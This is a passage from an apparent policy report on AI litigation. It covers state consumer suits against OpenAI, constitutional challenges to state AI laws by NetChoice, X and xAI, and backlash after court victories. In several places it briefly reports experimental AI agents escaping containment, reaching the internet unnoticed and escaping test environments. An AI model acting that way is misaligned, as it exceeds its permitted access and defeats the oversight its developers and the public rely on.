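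The penalty depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, tens of thousands of them under 13. If the court found one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum would be $200 million. One violation for each of two million users would make it $20 billion. The larger maximum gives a state bargaining power even if no judge would impose it.

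California seeks a court order to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance, the return of money wrongly obtained, the surrender of profits from the violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. To get a larger penalty, the state would need to count misleading statements or misled customers. California courts have allowed this, and in 2022 an appeal court approved a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. The order to change OpenAI's testing is likely to matter more than the money. A judge would decide the unfair-competition claim without a jury, so California does not have the advantage of local jurors that the eight states may be seeking.

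### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI has replied publicly that it already protects children. After Florida sued, it listed a more protective version of ChatGPT for minors, a tool that estimates users' ages, and controls for parents, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). In October it added that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or similar purposes, as Levy reports. The average is weak evidence about the cases the states describe, which involve a small number of people who used the chatbot for hours. The protections are more relevant, especially to whether an injunction is still necessary, but OpenAI introduced most of them after the earliest harms.

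OpenAI also argues that the states are treating an industry-wide problem as one company's fault. A spokesman told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that every major AI lab has identified the challenge over which California is suing. OpenAI said it had published detailed reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and offered to work with the state on standards for the whole industry.

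Showing that competitors have similar problems is a weak legal defence, since it does little to help a company that has misled its customers. But if every lab has trouble containing its agents, the state will find it harder to prove that OpenAI fell below a reasonable standard of care, because courts often consider normal industry practice. The argument is largely correct as a comment on policy, because an order against OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to run the same experiments and might even give them an advantage.

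### Private lawyers working for a share

Like Mississippi in 1994, several of the states rely on private firms. Lawyers from Keller Postman signed Florida's complaint alongside the state's own. In April 2026, before Florida had sued and almost three months before the break-in, Iowa asked for permission to hire Kibler Fowler & Cave for a possible case against OpenAI. In *Retention of Special Counsel* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), the state's chief deputy attorney general recommended a contingent fee, under which the firm gets a share of any money recovered. He noted that the claims were novel and that no court had yet decided such a case. The eight states share counsel, though it is unclear whether that counsel is Kibler Fowler & Cave.

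Small states have a good reason to hire outside law firms. Bloomberg Law's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* quotes Nebraska's attorney general saying his consumer team has six or seven lawyers on any given day. It also reports that one firm working for several states typically takes 20 per cent. Gibson Dunn (2026), a law firm that defends companies in such cases, cites a warning from California's district attorneys that these arrangements undermine public confidence in law enforcement.

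The fee also affects what a campaign is likely to achieve. A lawyer on a 20 per cent fee would earn $200 million from a $1 billion settlement, but nothing extra if OpenAI also agreed to outside inspection of its training runs. Such a lawyer has a reason to prefer more money to stricter terms. Attorneys general make the final decision, but they depend on those lawyers for advice about what they could win at trial. Only government lawyers signed California's complaint, which is one reason to expect the state to press harder for changes in testing.

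### What a settlement would establish

OpenAI will most likely settle with most of the states, judging by the tobacco and Meta cases. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike open-ended liability. Chat GPT Is Eating the World counted around 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI in mid-October, plus 29 copyright suits, and argued that bankruptcy had become a realistic possibility. Bankruptcy would limit the states' ability to collect penalties, but it would not normally stop them from enforcing orders that protect the public. A state worried that OpenAI could not pay should therefore care more about the settlement's rules for the company's conduct than about the amount of money.

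Such a settlement would bind only OpenAI and the states that signed. It would not decide whether a chatbot is a product, whether poor containment of an experimental model is an unfair practice, or how much testing is enough, so another developer could dispute these points in the next case. Families could continue their own suits, as smokers did after the 1998 tobacco settlement, because a state can normally give up only its own claims.

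A settlement could contain rules that no American legislature has managed to pass, or that courts might strike down if one did. It could restrict how a chatbot talks to teenagers, require companies to report every loss of control to the states, or require independent containment tests before a model gets internet access. Such terms would show that the rules were technically workable and give legislators a text to copy. The tobacco precedent suggests that the states would then need matching statutes for companies that did not sign, and those companies could challenge the statutes in court in ways that signatories could not.

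The tobacco settlement also shows that a contract can become outdated. The 1998 agreement covered cigarettes but not e-cigarettes, so when Juul began selling e-cigarettes with advertising that appealed to young people, the states had to investigate and sue again. In 2022 and 2023, Juul agreed to pay about $900 million in two multistate settlements. Terms written for ChatGPT in 2027 might fit OpenAI's products of 2029 just as badly. Duties defined by what a system can do, such as acting on other people's computers, would last longer than duties tied to a named product.

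### Who would enforce it

Each state enforces the tobacco agreement in its own courts, and the National Association of Attorneys General helps to coordinate. Smokers cannot enforce it. This arrangement has worked moderately well for visible breaches. California sued R.J. Reynolds for placing cigarette advertisements in magazines with many teenage readers, and in 2002 a judge found that the company had broken the agreement and fined it $20 million. An appeal court later upheld the finding but told the judge to reconsider the amount. Disputes over payments went to arbitration, and those over the 2003 payments lasted a decade.

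A court order is stronger than a promise because a state that proves a breach does not have to prove the original case again. Facebook accepted an order from the US Federal Trade Commission over privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 after the Commission accused it of breaking that order. States that settle with OpenAI will therefore want a judge in each state to adopt the terms as an order and have the power to punish violations.

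Detecting a violation would be the harder part. Anyone can see a billboard, but only OpenAI's staff can see whether an experimental model has reached the internet, and sometimes they have missed it. An attorney general with seven consumer lawyers could not check this. The states would need an outside monitor with access to the company's systems, paid by OpenAI but appointed by the states or the court, and a rule on who settles technical disagreements between the monitor and the company. If a dozen state judges each interpreted a clause about adequate containment, they might well disagree. OpenAI would then have to follow the strictest interpretation, because it could not run its laboratory differently for each state when a model is trained in one place.

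California has another means of control over OpenAI. KQED reports that the company's conversion to a for-profit was tied to an agreement with the state's attorney general. He could try to enforce that agreement without proving that OpenAI had misled or harmed anyone. He also already oversees the non-profit foundation behind the company, because attorneys general supervise charities.

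## Test cases brought against AI rules

Companies sued by states over AI also bring test cases of their own against the states. When a legislature passes a law aimed at AI or social media, a company or trade association often asks a federal judge to block it before it takes effect. The order may protect only the company that sued, but a state will seldom keep enforcing a law against other companies once a judge has found it unconstitutional. Judges elsewhere can also treat the ruling as persuasive authority.

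### Suing before the law takes effect

A company can challenge a law without first breaking it and being fined. Since *Ex parte Young* (1908), federal courts have let people sue the state official, usually the attorney general, who would enforce an unconstitutional law. The company has to show that it wants to do something the law appears to forbid and that it faces a credible threat of enforcement.

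It normally asks for a preliminary injunction, which stops enforcement until the case ends. Under the Supreme Court's test, it must show that:

1. it is likely to win the case;
2. it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order;
3. the balance of hardship between the two sides favours it;
4. the order would serve the public interest.

A challenger who is likely to win a free-speech case often meets the other conditions for a preliminary injunction too, because the Supreme Court has held that even a brief loss of First Amendment rights is irreparable harm.

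These cases move quickly because the questions are mostly legal, there is no jury, and the law's effective date acts as a deadline. The losing side can also appeal at once, whereas Character.AI needed permission to appeal in the Garcia case and did not get it. A constitutional objection to an AI law can therefore reach an appeal court within months. Two years after Garcia sued, no appeal court has yet decided whether a chatbot is a product.

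Challengers who sue before a law is enforced are at a disadvantage because they often have to attack the whole law (a facial challenge) instead of its effect on one company (an as-applied challenge). In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a facial challenge under the First Amendment succeeds only if the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, which requires examining everything the law covers.

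### The constitutional arguments

Most challengers rely first on the First Amendment, which limits laws that compel speech as well as laws that restrict it. Much of the argument in AI cases is about which of three tests the judge should apply, because that determines how hard the law is to defend. Under strict scrutiny, which usually applies to laws that regulate speech because of its content, the state must have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means, and it normally loses. Commercial speech gets the intermediate *Central Hudson* test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest without being more extensive than necessary. The *Zauderer* test, which applies to requirements to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about a product, is the easiest for the state to pass.

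The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts have inferred that a state may not unduly burden that commerce. AI developers can readily object to state AI laws on this ground because they train a model once and sell it everywhere. But in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped crates, although nearly all the farms were in other states. A state law that treats local and outside companies alike is now hard to defeat with this argument.

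A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Preemption requires a federal law that conflicts with a state law or occupies the field. There is no general federal AI statute, so challengers arguing preemption mostly rely on websites' immunity under Section 230.

### NetChoice's campaign

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, has run the largest campaign of this kind. The campaign began in 2021 with suits against Florida and Texas laws on how social media companies moderate posts, and those suits led to the *Moody* ruling. In 2023 NetChoice turned to laws meant to protect children online. The table covers 12 of these laws, some of which NetChoice challenged together with another trade group.

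| State law | First ruling on an injunction | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, age checks and parental consent | Blocked, August 2023 | Permanently blocked |
| California, design code for children | Blocked, September 2023 | Blocked |
| Ohio, parental consent | Blocked, February 2024 | Permanently blocked, on appeal |
| Mississippi, age checks and parental consent | Blocked, July 2024 | In force after an appeal ruling |
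| Texas, duties towards minors | Partly blocked, August 2024 | Partly blocked |
| Utah, age checks and design limits | Blocked, September 2024 | Blocked |
| California, "addictive" feeds | Mostly refused, December 2024 | Mostly upheld on appeal |
| Florida, age limits for accounts | Blocked, June 2025 | In force after an appeal ruling |
| Tennessee, age checks and parental consent | Refused, June 2025 | In force |
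| Georgia, age checks and parental consent | Blocked, June 2025 | Blocked |
| Colorado, health warnings for minors | Blocked, November 2025 | Blocked |
| Louisiana, age checks and parental consent | Permanently blocked, December 2025 | Permanently blocked |

Ten of the 12 trial judges blocked all or a large part of the law before them, the judge in the California feeds case blocked a small part, and only the Tennessee judge refused to block any of it. Appeal courts then let the Mississippi and Florida laws take effect, which left eight of the ten laws wholly or partly blocked at the end of 2025. Trial judges were evidently more sympathetic to the challengers than the appeal courts for the South were.

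Victories in earlier cases became arguments in later ones. When the Supreme Court declined to block Mississippi's law in August 2025, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional, noting that seven other federal trial courts had blocked similar laws. Those rulings were not independent of one another, since NetChoice had brought most of the cases with much the same arguments. Kavanaugh still voted against NetChoice because it had not shown that the balance of harms favoured it. NetChoice cited its Colorado victory when it sued Minnesota in April 2026 over a law that makes users acknowledge a warning before they can continue to a social media site. Its complaint calls the Colorado requirement "materially similar" (NetChoice, 2026).

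States use rulings from NetChoice's cases too, starting with those it lost. They also cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites under intermediate scrutiny. In November 2025 the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama applied the same level of scrutiny to Florida's social media law and thought the law would probably survive.

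In the appeal over California's feeds law, the judges thought that the law's effect might differ from one platform to another, so an association could not easily litigate for all of them. Meta and TikTok then sued separately, and on 5 August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose denied them preliminary injunctions (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). An association can spread the cost of a campaign among its members and spare them the bad publicity of suing over child safety. It will lose both advantages if more courts insist on separate suits.

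### California: from social media reports to training data

Elon Musk's companies have brought most of the suits that directly concern AI, and the precedent they rely on most comes from a social media case. A California law, AB 587, required large platforms to report to the state how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. X Corp., the owner of X (formerly Twitter), sued in 2023 and lost before the trial judge. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that ruling. It held that the reporting rule compelled companies to take positions on controversial subjects, that this was not commercial speech, and that the rule probably failed strict scrutiny. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

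X also joined a challenge to a California law that made large platforms remove or label deceptive AI-made content about elections. A judge struck down the law in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230. X made the same argument in Minnesota, where sharing a deepfake to influence an election can be a crime. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, Judge Laura Provinzino threw out the Section 230 claim without deciding whether the law violates free speech. The California law imposed duties on platforms, whereas Minnesota's punishes whoever knowingly shares the fake, so a Section 230 win in one state does not guarantee a win in the other.

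On 29 December 2025 xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, challenged California's AB 2013. The law requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train a generative model. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources of the data, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. xAI argued that the law compelled speech, was vague, and took its property by destroying trade secrets. It said its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

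Judge Jesus Bernal refused an injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He treated the disclosure as commercial speech because it helps people choose between models, for example by telling them whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI suspected that the state wanted to influence what models say, but Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this. He thought the law probably met the lenient *Zauderer* test, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases of misleading advertising.

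On vagueness, Bernal noted that the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list, and that xAI used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint. He also found that xAI had not shown that the law would expose trade secrets, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made this claim harder to support by publishing their own summaries. Before the ruling, Bahrad Sokhansanj noted in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026) that if California accepts summaries that general, xAI would have to explain why its own would reveal more.

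The ruling is a weaker win for California than it appears, because Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win under *Central Hudson* once there was more evidence about whether such summaries help consumers. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the two sides finished their main briefs in July. That court has to decide whether a list of datasets is more like a product label or a report on hate speech, and its decision will bind federal trial courts in nine states.

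### Minnesota: a judge who did not reach the constitutional question

Minnesota banned AI tools that make realistic nude or sexual images of real people without their consent. Only one of 198 legislators voted against the ban, which allows penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, almost three months after the law was enacted and five days before it took effect. Two days later, the company asked for an emergency order.

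Judge Donovan Frank of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused the request on 31 July. He wrote that such a delay suggested the harm was not immediate, and cited *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), in which a maker of satirical videos had waited too long to challenge Minnesota's election deepfake law. The same man had won against California's equivalent laws. Opponents of AI rules had thus created a precedent that Minnesota could use against the next challenger.

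Frank refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September, again partly because of the delay. He found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). xAI had not disputed the harm. Frank relied partly on a study estimating that Grok's image tool produced about three million sexualised images in its first 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children.

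The free-speech question is still open, and it is not frivolous. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, reports that the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and the free-speech organisation FIRE also thought some of the wording went too far. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cited *Moody* and argued that xAI had effectively conceded that the law has many constitutional uses. A narrower as-applied challenge could avoid that problem. The law is in force, and eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* reports that it led xAI to change Grok in the state before the ruling.

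### Colorado: a law that disappeared without a ruling

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the first broad state law on AI, covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that help decide matters such as hiring, lending, housing and education. Developers of these systems and companies using them would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended differences between groups. Developers would also have had to disclose how they trained their systems, and companies using them would have had to assess their impact.

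xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the act took effect, with six constitutional claims. It argued that building a model is itself expression, and that the state was trying to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026). It objected especially to an exemption for systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

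The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April on xAI's side. Three days later, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved an agreement between the parties. His *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) bars the attorney general from enforcing the act, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's future request for an injunction. xAI need not make that request until 28 days after the state finishes writing its detailed rules. The law firm alert *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a promise not to enforce the law against xAI, but the order's wording is not limited to xAI. Eighteen days after suing, xAI had therefore obtained a pause that appears to cover the whole industry, without a ruling on its claims.

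On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, and the 2024 act never took effect. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. It keeps transparency and documentation duties and consumer rights (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026), but drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It is stricter on business in at least one way, because it voids contract clauses that make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of such tools (Holland & Knight, 2026).

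The suit was probably the final trigger for replacing the act rather than the main cause. Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser had both criticised the act before xAI sued, and legislators had already postponed it. But the suit's timing helped the act's opponents, because the state had little reason to defend a law that its own governor disliked. The case was still paused in mid-November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The replacement should take effect on 1 January 2027, though the agreed pause on enforcement also covers it. No court has decided whether a state may require AI developers to prevent discrimination, so neither side can cite the case as precedent on that question.

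### The federal task force

The Justice Department entered the Colorado case four months after President Trump signed a December 2025 executive order on state AI laws. The order told the department to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a policy of minimal regulation. The department's January 2026 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, lists the expected grounds as burdens on interstate commerce, preemption by existing federal regulations, and any other illegality. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes a separate body, which coordinates the department's enforcement against misuse of AI.

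An executive order cannot preempt a state law, so the task force has to find a valid legal claim and persuade a judge. The law firm Baker Botts expected this to be slow. The Commerce Department was supposed to list burdensome state laws by 11 March 2026, but Cooper and colleagues noted in late April that it had not published the list.

In Colorado the department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, rather than relying on commerce or preemption. It said that companies afraid of liability for unintended differences between groups would adjust their models by race and sex, and that the act's diversity exemption permitted deliberate discrimination. This choice had a procedural advantage, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to join an equal-protection case that the attorney general certifies as important.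 The judge let the department in on the day it asked. According to Proskauer (2026), the intervention appears to have been the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law. Cooper and colleagues point out that the department's announcement did not mention the task force, so it is unclear how much of the work the task force did.

In Minnesota, the Justice Department filed only a statement of interest, which lets the government advise a court without becoming a party. It argued that the state's definition of intimate images was broader than the federal one and would cover an artificial picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). It also warned against state measures that weaken national security. Judge Frank refused the injunction anyway. In these two cases, federal support has coincided with one repeal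 and one defeat, and has not yet produced a ruling against a state AI law.

### One national market or fifty

The challengers' best argument is that developers cannot easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state's rules can end up applying to everyone, including people who had no vote there. Small companies also find it harder than large ones to follow dozens of different laws. Polis and Weiser themselves complained that a "state-by-state patchwork" made it harder to build a strong technology sector. And if a model's answers are speech, or if choosing what it learns is an editorial decision, a state could use safety or fairness rules to change speech it disapproves of.

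The states reply that Congress has passed nothing to replace their laws, and that protecting consumers is one of their traditional jobs. In the California case, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the training-data summary "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Free-speech groups are divided. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for transparency laws because a few large companies control what the public can learn about their models.

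The national-market argument is stronger against rules on how to train or contain a model, which can't be confined to one state, than against rules on outputs. xAI's changes to Grok in Minnesota suggest that a company can filter outputs by location at a tolerable cost. Courts have not accepted the argument as a reason to strike down an AI law, and after the pork case they are unlikely to do so often. The argument is better suited to Congress, which is considering whether to preempt state AI laws.

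### Which kinds of rule have survived

| Law | Challenger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California, reports on moderating hate speech and disinformation | X Corp. | Blocked on appeal, then settled |
| California, platforms' duties over election deepfakes | X Corp. and others | Struck down under Section 230 |
| California, training-data summaries | xAI | In force, on appeal |
| Minnesota, election deepfakes | X Corp. | Section 230 claim rejected, speech claim left open |
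| Minnesota, AI-made nude images | xAI | In force, speech claim undecided |
| Colorado, duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | xAI and the United States | Repealed before it took effect |

Rules that require factual disclosure about a product have done best in court, and rules that demand a company's opinion on a disputed subject have done worst. In August 2024, in NetChoice's case against California's design code for children, the Ninth Circuit blocked a rule that made companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material. The judges thought this made private companies act as censors for the state. A trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to block either of the state's climate disclosure laws (*Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended the law that requires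 companies to report the financial risks they face from climate change, but not the one that requires them to report their emissions. It gave no reasons, so this only hints that judges distinguish between reporting a number and reporting a judgment.

This suggests that AI safety laws should be easiest to defend in court when they require developers to disclose facts, such as which tests they ran, what the results were and how much computing power they used. Laws that require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, as California's SB 53 does, are harder to defend because such a plan contains judgments. They are still easier to defend than AB 587, since the risk of a model helping to make a weapon is less politically divisive than the definition of hate speech. Sokhansanj warns that xAI's narrow reading of *Zauderer*, if the courts adopted it, would threaten SB 53, New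 York's similar RAISE Act, and ordinary financial and health disclosures. SB 53 also lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, which AB 2013 does not explicitly allow.

Incident-reporting rules are probably easier to defend in court. A report that an agent escaped its test environment is factual, and companies in other industries have long had to report accidents. The trade-secret claim is also weaker if the report goes to a regulator and not to the public. The law would need to define "incident" clearly, because the obvious challenge is that the term is vague, and a developer may run thousands of tests in which a model misbehaves slightly.

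Whether audit rules survive legal challenges depends on what the auditor examines. Checking whether a developer's containment works is an inspection of conduct, like a factory fire inspection. Checking whether a chatbot's answers are biased or harmful would invite the objections that succeeded against California's design code and that xAI raised in Colorado. No court has ruled on an AI audit requirement, so this is a prediction from related cases, and a Supreme Court that dislikes compelled disclosure could prove it wrong.

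### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

A private suit now challenges voluntary safety measures, which companies could adopt to avoid constitutional disputes. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on 21 September that the plaintiffs accuse the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. SpaceXAI belongs to Musk, whose businesses are challenging state AI rules in other courts while defending against this claim of excessive caution. No ruling in the case had come to light by early December 2026.

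The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A plan by competitors to limit what they produce is normally illegal whatever its purpose, and safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that a defence could not rest on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable. A company that loses such a case pays three times the damages.

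The plaintiffs still have a difficult case. They must show an agreement, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Each company is free to slow down on its own. Competitors may also jointly ask the government for regulation, even regulation that would hurt their customers, so the public calls for a slowdown that AI executives made in September are probably lawful in themselves. Subscribers would also have to prove what they lost when a company delayed a model they had never seen.

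If the suit fails because there was no agreement, it will leave open whether AI companies may agree to pause. If it succeeds, companies will be reluctant even to discuss common limits on training. Either way, the safest legal basis for a coordinated slowdown is a statute that requires it, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. But if a state passed such a statute, AI companies could challenge it before it took effect, as xAI did in Colorado.

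## Backlash against court victories

A company that loses in court can ask a legislature to change the law the judge applied, and in many states voters can amend the constitution themselves. Some scholars think this happens so regularly that a campaign can end up worse off after winning a case than if it had never sued.

### What counts as backlash

Backlash is political or legal opposition that would not have arisen, or would have been weaker, without a ruling or campaign. Complaints from people who already disliked a cause are backlash only to the extent that they go beyond what would have happened without the ruling. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened, so they have to estimate it. They can extend the trend from before the ruling, compare places with and without a ruling, or tell randomly chosen people about a ruling and see whether their views differ from those of people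 who were not told.

*Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) defines backlash in public opinion as a "large, negative, and enduring shift" after an event that threatens the status quo. A dip in the polls that disappears within a few months would not count.

A reversal on appeal is rarely backlash. It counts as backlash only if public anger swayed the judges, which is hard to show. The Australian judges who overturned the DABUS ruling were correcting what they saw as a legal mistake, and presumably would have done so even if the case had drawn no public attention.

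Backlash is easier to trace when it takes the form of an overriding statute or constitutional amendment, because the sponsors usually explain their reasons. How easily opponents can override a ruling depends on the law behind it. A legislature can pass an ordinary bill to rewrite a consumer statute or replace judge-made rules on defective products. Only the Supreme Court or an amendment to the US Constitution can undo a Supreme Court ruling based on the First Amendment. In AI litigation, this puts injured families and attorneys general at greater risk of having their victories overridden, because they mostly sue under laws that a legislature can change, while developers who challenge state AI laws mostly rely on the Constitution.

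An immunity law protects a whole industry from a type of claim in every court, and may end suits already under way. A shift in public opinion has no legal effect of its own, but can change who wins the next election and how willing other judges are to follow the ruling.

### Same-sex marriage, from Hawaii to *Obergefell*

Most of the evidence on backlash comes from the campaign for same-sex marriage, because courts in different states ruled at different times and pollsters asked about the subject throughout. In 1991 three same-sex couples, represented by a private lawyer, sued Hawaii for the right to marry. The American Civil Liberties Union and Lambda Legal, a leading gay-rights litigation group, declined to join. In 1993 the state's supreme court unexpectedly held that Hawaii needed a compelling reason to exclude same-sex couples from marriage, and sent the case back for trial. Same-sex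 couples still could not marry in Hawaii or anywhere else in the world.

Congress responded with the Defense of Marriage Act of 1996, which passed by 342 votes to 67 in the House and 85 to 14 in the Senate. It let each state refuse to recognise same-sex marriages from other states and barred the federal government from recognising any. Klarman (2013), in *How Same-Sex Marriage Came to Be*, reports that 35 states had passed laws or constitutional provisions against same-sex marriage by 2001. Hawaii's voters voted against the couples in 1998, by 69 per cent to 31.

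This was backlash. Only three states had a statute against same-sex marriage in May 1993, and the House committee described the federal bill in its report as a response to the Hawaii case.

GLAD, a New England gay-rights group, chose the next states more carefully. It helped bring suits in Vermont and then in Massachusetts, where amending the constitution takes years. Vermont's high court ruled in 1999 that same-sex couples must have the benefits of marriage, and the legislature created civil unions in 2000. Sixteen legislators who had voted for civil unions lost their seats that autumn. Massachusetts' high court went further in *Goodridge v. Department of Public Health* in November 2003, and Massachusetts became the first state to let same-sex couples marry.

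Opponents in other states moved faster. Thirteen states voted on constitutional bans on same-sex marriage in 2004, and every ban passed, by 86 per cent to 14 in Mississippi. Ten more states adopted bans in the next two years. Klarman thinks the issue may have decided the 2004 presidential election. President Bush won Ohio by about two percentage points on the day its voters approved a ban by 24 points.

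Later defeats also came from voters. In 2008 Californians overturned their high court's ruling for same-sex marriage with 52 per cent of the vote. Iowa's supreme court ruled unanimously for same-sex couples in 2009, and the next year voters removed the three justices who were up for a retention vote, which no Iowa justice had lost in 50 years.

The results changed in 2012, when voters in Maine, Maryland and Washington became the first in any state to approve same-sex marriage. The next year the Supreme Court struck down the ban on federal recognition in *United States v. Windsor*, and federal judges used its reasoning to strike down one state ban after another. In November 2014 an appeals court upheld the bans in four Midwestern and Southern states, creating a disagreement among the appeals courts. The Supreme Court resolved it in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), ruling five to four that same-sex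 couples may marry in every state. The decision made the state amendments unenforceable, and Congress repealed the 1996 act in 2022.

### Klarman's thesis

Michael Klarman, a legal historian at Harvard, first made his backlash argument about *Brown v. Board of Education*. He argued that the ruling's main effect in the South was to strengthen the most extreme segregationists. White moderates lost ground, and black protesters in the early 1960s met more violence as a result. Northern disgust at that violence helped pass the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so *Brown* may have helped the cause indirectly, but Klarman also thinks racial attitudes were already improving and the Court interrupted the process.

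He extended the argument to marriage in 2005. Rulings that run ahead of public opinion, he wrote, "mobilize opponents, undercut moderates, and retard the cause they purport to advance". Courts can act well before the public is ready, which legislatures rarely do. Such a ruling puts the subject on the agenda while opponents outnumber supporters and often care more about it, and it forces politicians who would rather avoid the subject to take a side.

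Klarman's 2013 account is less gloomy. It describes the political damage but concludes that the litigation probably helped same-sex marriage in the long run by getting people to discuss it, leading more couples to want it, and producing thousands of married couples whom neighbours and colleagues could see. Support kept rising during the backlash. In one series of polls, opponents' lead over supporters fell from 29 percentage points in 2004 to 12 in 2008.

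### Keck's reply

Keck (2009), in *Beyond Backlash*, divides the backlash thesis into three claims: that defeats at the polls regularly follow victories in court, that the law ends up worse than before, and that another strategy would have worked better.

Keck accepts much of the first claim, including that *Goodridge* probably helped Bush in Ohio and Iowa. But the effect in Massachusetts was the opposite. Supporters of same-sex marriage there survived all seven primary challenges in 2004, unseated two opponents and picked up further seats. In 2007, opponents failed to get the votes of a quarter of the legislators, which they needed to put an amendment to the voters. Keck found no discernible electoral reaction in New Jersey or Connecticut.

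His answer to the second claim is a comparison of state laws just before the Hawaii ruling with those in November 2008:

| State law | May 1993 | November 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute against same-sex marriage | 3 | 45 |
| Constitutional ban on same-sex marriage | 0 | 27 |
| Consensual sodomy a crime | 23 | 0 |
| Job discrimination over sexual orientation illegal | 8 | 20 |
| Benefits for same-sex partners of state employees | 0 | 15 |
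| Some legal rights for same-sex couples generally | 0 | 11 |
| Marriage licences for same-sex couples | 0 | 2 |

The bans took away few rights that anyone had, because no state had allowed same-sex marriage before the lawsuits, so the campaign did less badly than it appears from the first two rows. The bans still did harm in some places. Seventeen of the constitutional bans also covered, or might have covered, civil unions and similar arrangements, and Michigan's supreme court used that state's ban to end benefits for public employees' partners. Against this, about 80,000 couples had entered marriages, civil unions or partnerships by the end of 2007.

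Keck suggests several ways that progress can continue despite losses at the polls. Once courts had ordered marriage, civil unions looked like a moderate compromise, and legislators who would once have avoided voting for them could do so. A ruling also shifts the burden of action to opponents. Before *Goodridge*, opponents in Massachusetts only had to block a bill, but afterwards they had to pass a constitutional amendment. Couples who had married also lobbied to keep that right.

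The table does not show that lawsuits caused the gains. Society was changing anyway, and the murder of a gay student in Wyoming in 1998 prompted many of the hate-crime laws that Keck also counts. He concedes one piece of evidence for backlash. Six states extended their anti-discrimination laws to gay people in the two years before the Hawaii ruling, but only four did so in the six years after it. At the earlier rate, 18 would have done so. The shortfall of 14 probably overestimates the backlash, because the most willing states had already acted.

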